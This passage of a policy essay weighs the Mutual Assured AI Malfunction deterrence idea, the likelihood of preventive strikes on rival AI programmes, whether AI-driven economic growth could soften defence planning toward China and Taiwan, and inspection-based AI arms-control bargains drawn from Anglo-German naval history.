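Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sought dominance would expect its rivals to covertly spoil its training runs and, if that failed, to damage its data centres. To keep this from escalating, they recommend clear warnings about the sequence of responses and placing data centres far from cities. They also note that American officials seriously considered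 crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and cyberattacks might not stop a programme. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, among others, Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

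On balance, economic gains from AI probably make a preventive attack less likely. A government that wants to keep a conflict small has reason not to attack a data centre that runs hospitals and payments for millions of people. But civilian use would also make a military project easier to hide, and a suspicious rival would know that. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

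### How gains could still soften defence plans

In its strongest form, the abundance argument is that planners will keep looking at capabilities, but wealth could still change what they are told to prepare for, what they can spend, or what the other side can build.

Defence could take a smaller share of national income if richer voters preferred to spend on other things. Suppose a country with an income of 100 spends 4 on defence. After ten years of growth at 10 per cent a year, its income is 259. If it then halves defence's share, the defence budget is still 5.2, or 30 per cent more than before. A smaller share is therefore a poor sign that planners have softened their assumptions. Better signs would be a ministry cancelling programmes that it had justified by a rival's future strength, or keeping spending flat in absolute terms while the rival's economy grew. Tight budgets did more than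 trade to hold Tirpitz back after 1911, and rapid economic growth would ease that kind of pressure.

Planners could also stop treating a former rival as a potential enemy, as British ministers did when they stopped counting American battleships. If American planners did this with China, they would no longer use its shipyards and data centres to decide how many submarines and chips their own forces needed, just as they don't size their navy against France's. This could happen even if China's capabilities stayed the same, and it would ease worst-case planning more than any budget cut. Greater wealth could contribute to the change by making some disputes over resources pointless.

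Taiwan is the hardest obstacle to such a change, because the dispute is over who should rule the island. Drexler admits in a footnote to his payoff table that the five-point gap may undervalue the pleasure of "reclaiming sacred national soil". AI-driven growth would also make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. A settlement over Taiwan would do more to remove China from the American list than a large rise in both countries' incomes.

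Economic gains from AI could help most by giving states a reason to keep to limits. *IAEA Solution* (2022) examines whether states in a technology race could strike a bargain like the one behind nuclear controls, sharing some technology in return for some restraint. For AI, a country might accept inspectors in its largest data centres and a ceiling on its biggest training runs in return for chips or models from the other side. If that access were worth 1 per cent of the country's income each year, losing it by cheating would cost a tenth of a year's income over ten years, or half a year's income if the access were worth 5 per cent.

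Churchill's proposed naval holiday would have saved Germany money, but it offered no benefit that Britain could take away if Germany broke the agreement. An AI agreement could give each side benefits that it would lose by cheating, though the gain from cheating might also grow.

Planners on both sides could then prepare mainly for what the agreement allowed, with a reserve in case the other side broke it. The size of the reserve would depend on how quickly a country could switch civilian chips to forbidden work and how soon inspectors would notice. In 1912, Britain would have had about three years to respond to a German decision to build extra battleships. With AI, the warning might be a few weeks or less, so inspectors would have to watch the data centres continuously and the reserve would have to be ready in advance.
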